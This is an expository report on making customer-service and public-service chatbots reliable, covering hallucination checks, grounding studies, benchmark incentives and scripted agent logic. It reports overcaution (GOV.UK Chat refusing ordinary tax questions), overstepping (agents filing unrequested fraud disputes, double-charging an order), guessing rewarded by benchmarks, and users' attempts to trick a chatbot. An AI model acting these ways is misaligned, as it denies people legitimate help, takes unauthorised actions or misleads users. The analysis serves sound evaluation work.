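The developer sets a threshold, and the chatbot abstains when H is above it. If all ten answers contain the same false promise of 60 days, they form one group with a share of 1. Because ln 1 = 0, H is 0, and the chatbot gives the false answer. Ten correct answers would also score 0. The formula doesn't include the shop's actual policy, so no threshold can distinguish consistently false answers from consistently correct ones.

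Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method only for errors that vary from one answer to the next. It still detected many mistakes by the models of the time. It ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Consistent falsehoods are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. Counting falsehoods that repeat the same claim in different words would raise that share. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested four small models on longer replies and found that the warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim. After a first error, the model continues from it with apparent confidence.

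Grounding can make a false answer consistent across samples. If all ten samples draw on the page about Christmas gifts, they will probably all give 60 days. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to rephrase the question and also put it to other models. This can expose an error that depends on the wording or on one model's training, but it may miss a misconception common to all the models' training data.

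### Screening messages for harm

A guard classifier is a model that scores a message for categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If a score exceeds the developer's threshold, the program blocks the message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but causes more false alarms. The classifier can screen the user's message, the draft reply or both.

A guard classifier doesn't compare the reply with any facts, so it will pass "You have 60 days to return it" whatever the shop's policy is. An entailment check tests only whether the documents support the reply. If they include the lethal dose of a medicine, the check will pass a reply that repeats the dose to a suicidal user. A developer worried about both falsehood and harm therefore needs both kinds of check.

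GOV.UK Chat has one guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions and another that checks draft answers for advice, tone and quality. The Government Digital Service reports that users tried 508 times during the pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply, and that every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The count also includes only the attempts that the agency recognised, and successful ones are the most likely to go unnoticed.

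### A test with cancer questions

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested grounding on 62 questions about cancer in Japanese. They ran both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, with the top ten Google results, and with no documents. Half the questions came from the cancer site. The other half came from a public question forum and concerned matters the site didn't cover. The researchers instructed the chatbots to admit when they didn't know an answer.

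One of the researchers judged the replies and consulted a senior physician about doubtful ones. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained invented names or terms, or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. For example, chatbots without documents recommended a hospital in Sapporo that doesn't exist.

| Source and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Hallucinations | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
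|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer site, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Cancer site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

The study's abstract gives lower rates for the Google versions, 6% and 10%, but these cover only the questions the cancer site could answer.

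The chatbots without documents never declined a question, while the grounded ones declined between 19% and 65% of them. Some of the improvement must therefore come from abstention. To estimate how much, suppose that grounding made GPT-4 decline questions but left its remaining answers as unreliable as before. The Google version answered 30 questions, so it would have got about 11 wrong:

30 × 23/62 ≈ 11.

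GPT-4 without documents got 23 wrong, so abstention alone would have prevented about 12 errors. The Google version made 15 fewer errors, which means abstention could explain about four-fifths of the gain.

When the same calculation is made separately for questions the cancer site did and didn't cover, abstention accounts for about 4 of the 11 errors that the Google version of GPT-3.5 avoided. With the cancer site, abstention accounts for 14 of the 23 errors that GPT-4 avoided and 10 of the 23 that GPT-3.5 avoided. Across all four grounded chatbots, it accounts for about 57% of the gain. This assumes the declined questions were no harder than the rest. If they were harder, abstention contributed more.

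Good documents improved the answers themselves. On the 31 questions from the cancer site, GPT-3.5 made 15 errors without documents and 2 with the site. It declined one question, so abstention can explain at most one of the 13 avoided errors. The conditions were favourable because the questions came from the same site that supplied the answers.

Search results brought no such improvement on questions that the site didn't cover. The Google versions were wrong in 6 of 16 answers (38%) with GPT-4 and 11 of 22 (50%) with GPT-3.5, compared with 35% and 32% without documents. The samples are too small to show that search made the answers worse, but Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results included misinformation.

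A patient is better off with no answer than with the name of a hospital that doesn't exist, but a non-answer may be little help. Only 18 of the 116 non-answers pointed to another source, such as a cancer consultation centre. GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions whose answers were on the cancer site. Nishisako and colleagues suggest adding a scripted chatbot whose standard replies could explain when evidence is lacking or give a warning.

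Both models are old. Newer ones abstain more readily without documents, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on 52% of SimpleQA questions, so the gain from abstention may be smaller today.

### Newer tests in public services

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, found a similar trade-off with Google's Gemini models. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch for a referendum on resuming accession talks. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed a large share of the answers.

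The reviewers judged that the web version answered the question 91.5% of the time and the version using the articles 48.5%. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they lacked the information, the replies usually indicated this. Among replies that answered the question, 89% of those based on the articles were accurate, compared with 85% of those based on the web. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups contain different questions, but the result gives little reason to think that the curated articles made the answers much more accurate.

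GOV.UK Chat has a far larger and more current collection. It uses Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4 according to the October 2025 record. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both percentages apply to the same mix of questions, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate one and 12% none. Many of the inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false, because the agency's assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance.

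The agency also says the chatbot answers government questions better than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures for the comparison. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, found that general-purpose models were also mostly accurate on such questions, though some answers were significantly wrong.

Outside testers have found errors in the live service. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from LITRG, which works on tax for people with low incomes, describes a small test of tax questions in which accuracy appeared to be below 90%. The chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, although such a gift can be taxable. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment, it began with a confident "No", which is correct only if the person's total income stays below £35,000.

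The chatbot's guardrails stopped it from answering some other questions. Flanagan, a writer for Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got two refusals. On the third attempt, the chatbot displayed a message that its reply had failed the content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear, misleading or too close to professional advice.

### What grounding and checks do about bias

A grounded answer can inherit the slant of its documents. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of 187 web answers, or 35%. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Einarsson and colleagues did not assess the political slant of the replies, so the 35% shows only how often the model relied on material that could slant them.

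Ordinary quality checks would have missed much of this. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others, and the difference in hallucinations could have been due to chance. Instructions helped only a little. Listing trusted websites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to 21%.

A curated collection gives the operator more control, but the operator's choice of documents determines whose view the user reads. GOV.UK Chat draws only on government guidance, so if a charity and a ministry disagree about who qualifies for a benefit, users will get the ministry's interpretation.

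Unequal treatment is harder to catch, because the checks inspect one conversation at a time. Suppose the shop's policy allows 30 days for returns but lets managers make exceptions. The chatbot tells Brian about the exceptions and tells Ashley only about the 30 days. The policy supports both replies, and a guard classifier would flag neither. Repeated samples of Ashley's reply may also agree with each other. The prompt for OpenAI's sample check includes an instruction to make sure that a reply is "non-discriminatory", but a model given only Ashley's conversation can't compare her reply with Brian's.

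Grounding may narrow such gaps if both customers' questions retrieve the same passage, since the model then starts from the same facts. But retrieval, like the matching of messages to flows, may work less well for customers who write in a dialect or a second language. Only paired tests of the whole system would show whether it does. The Government Digital Service lists six criteria for judging GOV.UK Chat, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, but none involves comparing the replies that different groups of users receive.

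## The case for better-trained models, and whether they make scripts unnecessary

Training changes the model itself, so it can improve every conversation, including those no designer foresaw. A flow about overdraft fees helps only customers who ask about them, and a grounded chatbot is limited by the quality of its documents. A bank customer who writes "I can't go on" and asks about his debts needs a chatbot that notices the danger, even if nobody has written a flow for it. Training can also reduce unequal treatment on every subject at once, which a check on a single conversation can't do.

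The other remedies also rely on models to interpret messages, write answers or inspect drafts, so better models make scripts and checks work better. If models keep improving, a company might eventually give a model its written policies instead of a script.

### How training creates and removes errors

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, for example by rewarding good replies.

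OpenAI argued in 2025 that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little basis for predicting it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, OpenAI expects a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

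The argument compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging them. In the judging task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model has to tell them apart. Under certain conditions,

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is correct. If it is wrong 50% of the time when judging dates, it will be wrong nearly 100% of the time when writing the birthday itself, unless it abstains. The same applies to a shop's refund policy, because the model can't infer from the shop's name whether the period is 30 days or 60.

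Much of post-training relies on preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In another version, a model compares the replies in place of people, often by applying written principles.

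OpenAI says these methods have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they train a model to give answers that raters like, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. To a rater who doesn't know the shop's policy, "You have 60 days" may look more helpful than "I don't know the return period." The reward model then learns to favour the invented answer. Preference training also misses any bias that raters can't see, because a rater who reads Ashley's fairy tale without Brian's has no reason to mark it down.

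### Why ordinary scoring rewards guesses

Developers also judge their models by benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

Counting only correct answers can rank the less reliable model higher. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60 with no errors. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and about 30 wrong, and ranks higher with a score of about 70.

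OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (OpenAI's paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) The 25% guess now loses 2 points on average. The guessing model's total falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious model keeps its 60.

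Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer with a hallucination in it. OpenAI therefore doubts that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Developers can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines to answer far more often than o4-mini. But they haven't done so consistently. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

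Training can also reward a model for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model scores best on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards on several models and sets of questions. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A reward of 0.9 would be less useful to customers, because the model would score best by withholding even answers with an 85% chance of being right.

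### Partial answers and missing knowledge

Harmful requests raise a different problem, because a true answer can be dangerous. When people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, most want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to cause one. A model that can only comply or refuse handles such questions badly. Training for safe partial answers, which OpenAI calls safe completions, bases the reward on the content of the reply, lowering it for dangerous detail and raising it for other help. The model might name the products to keep apart and explain what to do after breathing the fumes, but give no quantities.

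Such a reply fails if it still includes the dangerous detail, as when ChatGPT warned CCDH's fictional teenagers against an activity but gave them a plan for it.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Anyone can download the model and run it without Moonshot's guardrails, so its abilities matter more than its refusals. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model became better at hacking as its training grew, although nobody had tried to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

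Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because much of hacking is general programming skill.

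Many harmful chatbot replies also draw on ordinary knowledge. Writing a starvation diet for Sophie, the invented 13-year-old, takes little more than adding up calories, and a model needs the same knowledge to help someone with diabetes plan meals. If the chatbot can search the web, it may find the material that its developer removed.

### How newer models compare with older ones

Each row of the table compares two models on the same test. The tests differ in difficulty, so figures can be compared only within a row. All rows except Moonshot's come from OpenAI.

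| Test | Older model | Newer model | Failures, older | Failures, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in ChatGPT traffic | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Wrong claims in ChatGPT traffic | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| False claims, Moonshot's hard prompts | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Hard conversations about suicide and self-harm | GPT-5 before October 2025 update | GPT-5 after update | 23% | 9% |
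| Hard prompts about self-harm | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | The model before GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The improvement is clearest for false claims. Their rate fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which both take extra time to reason, but by only 26% between the faster models, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. Comparing GPT-4o with gpt-5-thinking could therefore overstate the effect of better training, because some of the difference may come from longer reasoning. Kimi's rate also fell by 65%, on prompts that Moonshot deliberately made difficult.

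Harmful replies have not declined as steadily. The GPT-5 update improved replies about suicide and self-harm, and clinicians confirmed part of the gain, but two later models scored worse than their predecessors on self-harm tests. OpenAI's caveats about significance and live use suggest that these setbacks may be small in practice.

There are fewer matched comparisons for bias. Newer models did better than older ones in OpenAI's tests of political bias and of stereotypes tied to users' names, but neither test covers other clues to identity, such as dialect.

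### Following a policy over many turns

To handle a refund, a chatbot has to do more than answer truthfully. It has to identify the customer, find the order, apply the policy and change a record, often over many messages. Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, created a widely used test of this work. In the original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the model being tested receives a company's written policy and tools for working with its database, and a second model plays the customer. A program then compares the database with the correct final state.

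Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which estimates the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, its score for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. The final figure is the average over all tasks. With four runs, a task that succeeds three times counts as 0.75 towards pass^1 but as zero towards pass^4.

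In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. For the online shop, its pass^8 was below 25%. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, tested newer models on the shop and airline tasks of a later version, τ²-bench:

| Tasks and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, pass^1 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
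| Shop, pass^4 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Airline, pass^1 | 77.0% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Airline, pass^4 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |

If every shop task had the same 86% chance of success, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^4 would have been 0.86⁴, or about 55%. The actual figure was 71% because its failures clustered on certain tasks. A company can therefore find the requests that keep failing and write scripts for those first.

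These results probably understate what the three models can do. Zhang and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort and split each policy into documents that they had to open as needed. The airline's baggage allowance was in the document about booking, although a customer who changes a flight may need it too. The models opened that document in only 32% to 58% of conversations about baggage, and mostly failed when they didn't.

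Larger policies are much harder for models to follow. In March 2026 Sierra added a bank whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. The average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten actions. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, succeeded on 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% and 20.6%, and newer models may do better.

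Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best success rate at launch was only about 40%, even when Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed. Many models also took the right actions but then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who only needed a new card.

### Right results and skipped steps

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has published a broader test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026). It ran 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds, and on 78.2% in all three. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56% across the systems. The agents already had some structure, because the researchers' program routed each request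 to a part of the agent with its own instructions and tools.

Some failures did not show in the conversation. In one run, an agent's reply passed the test's checks, but the agent had charged a $15.50 order twice, which left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems, the reply was acceptable but the task failed in 650 runs, about a tenth of those in which the researchers graded the reply.

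An agent can also reach the right result by the wrong procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and grades the result and the procedure separately. In one banking task, a customer reports an error orally to a bank that requires written confirmation. Under American rules, the bank must tell him that he needs to confirm in writing and where to send the confirmation. An agent that files the dispute without telling him produces the correct record, but he may never learn that written confirmation is needed.

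Yu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 but none of the newest. The models reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but only 14% of runs also followed the required procedure. One missed requirement was enough to fail a run, but the automatic grading doesn't seem to have been too strict. Of the 120 runs that a software engineer also reviewed, the grading model approved the procedure in 33 and the engineer in 27.

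A script that fixed only the order of steps wouldn't have corrected most of the 466 runs that reached a good result through a faulty procedure. In 329 of them, the agent broke none of the rules that a program could check, such as those on order and permissions. It failed on requirements about what it told the customer, such as giving a notice or avoiding misleading promises. A bank could meet some of these requirements with prepared text.

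Yu and colleagues also tested one piece of fixed logic with GPT-5.4. In one mode, a program submitted each form only after the customer had confirmed its contents. In the other, the agent could submit the form itself. Full success was 21% with the program and 1% without it, but the grading included checks aimed specifically at direct submission. Without those checks, the figures were 21% and 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program guaranteed confirmation but did not measurably improve the rest of the model's work.

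### Why Salesforce added a script

Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform companies use to build AI agents. Its language, Agent Script, combines fixed program logic with a model's own decisions. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced the language on October 13, 2025, and the version of Agentforce built around it has been generally available since February 2026.

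In the earlier version, a language model decided every step from the customer's latest message. Salesforce's guidance for software architects describes several resulting faults. The same request could take different paths, so an agent that passed its tests might behave differently with customers. The agent had no persistent memory of earlier steps, so a small digression could make it lose what the customer had already told it, and it sometimes made customers repeat steps they had completed. A company that had to prove it followed a procedure couldn't rely on such an agent.

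Agent Script separates logic, which runs as ordinary code, from prompts, which the model interprets. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks that the customer has named both accounts and a valid amount, and that the amount is within the limit. It sets a stored value, `validation_passed`, to true only if these checks pass. Until then, the action `execute_transfer` is missing from the list of actions available to the model. The model therefore cannot transfer the money too early, whereas a prompt telling it to wait would only make that mistake less likely.

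The model still interprets most requests and writes the replies, so it can misread the customer or state the wrong limit. The script can also have faults. Salesforce warns that code meant to run after the model's turn is skipped if an action displays its result directly to the customer. A developer could put a safeguard in that code and not notice when it is skipped.

Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, gave similar reasons in an interview with Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that in financial services or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay." He denied that Salesforce had lost trust in language models, although one of its marketing executives had reportedly said that the company's trust in them had fallen over the previous year.

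Salesforce has a commercial interest in this argument, because a company that could just give its policies to a model would have less reason to buy Agentforce. Code is also cheaper to run than a model, and by Salesforce's account even simple conversations used to need at least three model calls. Salesforce relies mainly on engineering arguments and anecdotes, and doesn't give failure rates from before and after the change. But results from Sierra and from Zhang and colleagues support the claim that models are inconsistent, since every model they report on did worse over four runs than over one.

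Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a rigid rule that backfired. The company's service agent began recommending competitors' software to customers, so Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product. This made the agent useless to anyone who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce solved the problem by replacing the ban with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce. That instruction works only if the model has good judgement, which is a point in favour of better training.

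### What training leaves undone

Zhang and colleagues also measured what training and written rules each contribute. They used Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, and had it practise on invented customer requests. The original model diagnosed the failed conversations and added rules to the policy documents. The researchers then trained the model further by rewarding successful conversations. After two rounds, they tested the added rules and the training separately. The table shows success rates on tasks that the original model had solved in either none or all of four runs.

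| Tasks | Added rules only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, never solved before | 43.8% | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| Airline, never solved before | 26.7% | 5.0% | 43.3% |
| Shop, always solved before | 87.3% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Airline, always solved before | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.7% |

Rules helped more with tasks the model couldn't do, while training made it more consistent at tasks it could do. The first row covers only eight tasks, so the airline results are better evidence of the rules' advantage. With both rules and training, the small model's pass^1 in the shop rose from 72.6% to 85.1%, about level with the three large models.

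The model did not learn the airline's rules from training. The added rules included the baggage allowance during training, but when the researchers removed those rules, the trained model failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it didn't open the booking document. Even if the model had learned the allowance, the airline would have to retrain it after every policy change. Companies with better models therefore still need to write their policies down and keep them current.

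The added rules were only text for the model to read, so it could ignore them. In 44% of the failures Gemma diagnosed, it had read clear guidance but not followed it. Larger models follow instructions more reliably, and success on the older τ-bench tasks has risen from below 50% to above 80% since 2024. These gains and the fall in false claims weaken the case for a script for open questions with no required procedure. But models still skip steps and give inconsistent results often enough to matter where a mistake moves money or breaks a rule.

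Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who need a script at first but need it less as they prove reliable. The comparison fits steps that exist only because models make mistakes, such as a reminder to ask for the order number. It fits transfer limits and legal notices less well, because banks impose these on experienced staff too. If a model gives a required notice 99% of the time, 100 of every 10,000 customers don't get it, while a script can display the notice to every customer whose request the chatbot recognises.

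## Tests of whether structured dialogue makes chatbots more accurate

Researchers could test whether dialogue flows make a chatbot's statements more accurate by building two chatbots with the same model and documents, giving only one of them flows, asking both the same questions and checking every reply against the facts. Most published tests instead measure whether the chatbot took the right steps in the right order. *DialFork* (2026) distinguishes between these measures, noting that the usual categories of hallucination concern what a chatbot says, not how the conversation unfolds. For example, a shop's chatbot can follow every step correctly and still promise a customer 60 days when the shop allows 30.

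Chatbots with program-controlled steps usually followed procedures better than chatbots without them, sometimes by a wide margin. The evidence that they also make fewer false statements is much weaker and comes mainly from one small set of simulated chats.

### How well NeMo Guardrails recognised requests

Rebedea and colleagues introduced NeMo Guardrails in 2023 and evaluated its dialogue flows and its checks separately. To test the flows, they turned a public collection of banking messages into a chatbot with 77 canonical forms, short phrases that stand for what a customer wants. They then tested it on 231 new messages, at most three for each form. A model had to reproduce the developer's wording under exact matching, while similarity matching also accepted phrases close enough in meaning.

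| Model | Right canonical form, exact | Right canonical form, similar | Right next step, exact | Right next step, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76% | not tested | 78% | not tested |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 73% | 45% | 73% |
| Dolly 3B | 32% | 62% | 40% | 64% |

All of these models are long out of date. With 231 messages, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so text-davinci-003 (an early OpenAI model) and the much smaller Llama 2 did about equally well. More than half of GPT-3.5's mistakes no longer counted as mistakes under similarity matching, which suggests that its answers often captured the customer's meaning in different words.

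Most models found the right next step more often than the right canonical form, the label assigned to a message. A slightly wrong form need not lead to a wrong step, because the model can still propose the correct one when no flow matches. Under exact matching, text-davinci-003 found the right form for 77% of messages when given all the available examples, 65% with three per form and 50% with one.

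In a second test, on small talk, text-davinci-003 found the right form for 89% of messages and gave the right developer-written reply to 91%. The banking chatbot had no prepared replies to compare, and neither test included the same model without flows. The tests measured how reliably a message starts the right flow, but not whether customers would have received truer answers.

In *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested the toolkit on restaurant bookings with GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote two scripts meant to ask for the restaurant, date, time and number of people. They sent each script four opening messages, ten times each, and counted a success whenever the chatbot asked for at least one missing detail.

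Both scripts succeeded every time when the customer only asked to book a restaurant. When the customer also named the restaurant, one script succeeded three times in ten and the other seven in ten. When the message included the name, date and time, both failed every time. In total, 33 of the 80 attempts succeeded. In the failures, the chatbot typically said that it couldn't make bookings and suggested contacting the restaurant, so the customer got the model's own answer instead of the scripted dialogue.

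Joshi and colleagues were developing a rival system at Stanford University, and an expert in NeMo Guardrails might have written better scripts. The team's first script gave only one example of a booking request, although Rebedea and colleagues had found that each canonical form needs at least three examples. Even so, the test shows how easily a flow can fail to start when a customer gives more information than the developer's example does.

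### The results that came from checks

The best-known figures from the 2023 evaluation measure the moderation checks rather than dialogue flows. Rebedea and colleagues tested these checks on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless requests for help. They counted a harmful prompt as blocked if the chatbot did not answer it.

| Model and checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
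|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no checks | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, checks on message and reply | about 99% | 2% |
| text-davinci-003, no checks | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, check on message only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, checks on message and reply | 97% | 5% |

The gain for GPT-3.5 was about six prompts, far smaller than the older model's, because GPT-3.5's training already blocked most of the harmful prompts.

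Rebedea and colleagues tested the hallucination check, which compares repeated answers, on 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. A reply counted as a success if it said that the question had no answer or warned that it might be wrong. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 13 questions by itself and 19 with the check. Text-davinci-003 succeeded on none by itself and 14 with the check.

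None of the 20 questions had a true answer, so the test couldn't detect false alarms, and a check that flagged every reply would have scored 100%. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as giving the wrong return period for a shop that does accept returns.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the fact-checking guardrail on true answers and on similar false ones generated by text-davinci-003. Both GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 classified about 80% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy may be too low for a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies lack support in the documents, and the check is 80% accurate on both supported and unsupported replies. It would catch 40 of the 50 unsupported replies but also flag 190 of the 950 supported ones.

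### Medical interviews

Hospitals often interview patients after treatment, using a form that covers topics such as pain, smoking and quality of life. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of automating these interviews. They chose three forms. Two had only single-choice questions, 10 in one and 45 in the other. The third had 53 questions of several types, and some answers determined which questions came next.

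In the uncontrolled version, one prompt contained the form, the conversation so far and instructions for the whole interview. The model had to ask the questions, interpret the answers and decide when to move on or stop. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1.

The controlled version used only Qwen-plus and divided the work into steps. Before the interview, the model sorted related questions into groups. During the interview, it turned each group into a natural question and extracted the patient's answers. A program then used fixed rules to decide whether to ask again about anything unanswered, add follow-up questions that the answers required, or go on to the next group. For example, if a patient had quit smoking, the program added the questions about quitting.

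Qwen-plus also played the patients. One patient gave clear, short answers, another gave clear but long ones, and the third was vague or went off topic. In the uncontrolled version, all three models handled the short answers well but made many errors with the other two patients. The table adds up the errors of all three models.

| Error in the uncontrolled version | 45-question form | 53-question form |
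|---|---|---|
| Started in the middle | 1 | 5 |
| Ended too early | 2 | 28 |
| Took too long to respond | 17 | 14 |
| Changed a question | 19 | 43 |
| Repeated a question | 64 | 49 |
| Followed the wrong branch | no branches | 23 |
| Skipped or missed a question | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 114 | 187 |

The models failed in different ways. On the longest form, Qwen-plus accounted for 20 of the 28 interviews that ended too early, while DeepSeek-chat repeated questions most often. On the 45-question form, GPT-4.1 never finished within the 80-turn limit. Most of these errors are procedural, but some would damage the medical record. If a chatbot never asks about smoking, the record lacks that information, and if it changes a question, the patient may answer something the doctors didn't ask.

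The controlled version needed 64% fewer turns on the short form, 48.1% fewer on the middle one and 28.1% fewer on the longest, an average of 46.73%. The 48.1% figure excludes GPT-4.1, which never finished the middle form. Much of the reduction probably comes from asking related questions together. The uncontrolled chatbots might also have needed fewer turns if their prompt had told them to do this, so the 46.73% doesn't measure the effect of program control alone.

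Accuracy in this experiment meant recording the patient's answers correctly. With Qwen-plus, both versions recorded about 90% of answers correctly on the short form. On the longer forms, accuracy dropped significantly for the uncontrolled version but stayed high for the controlled one. The uncontrolled version sometimes recorded answers that weren't among the permitted options, or copied a patient's whole sentence into a blank instead of extracting the fact.

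The controlled version had another advantage that the uncontrolled one lacked. Before extracting an answer, it retrieved similar exchanges from a stored collection and showed them to the model as examples. Liu and colleagues had built that collection by having the same three simulated patients answer questions from the forms, so the controlled chatbot had examples of how its test patients talked. Some or all of the difference in accuracy could come from those examples.

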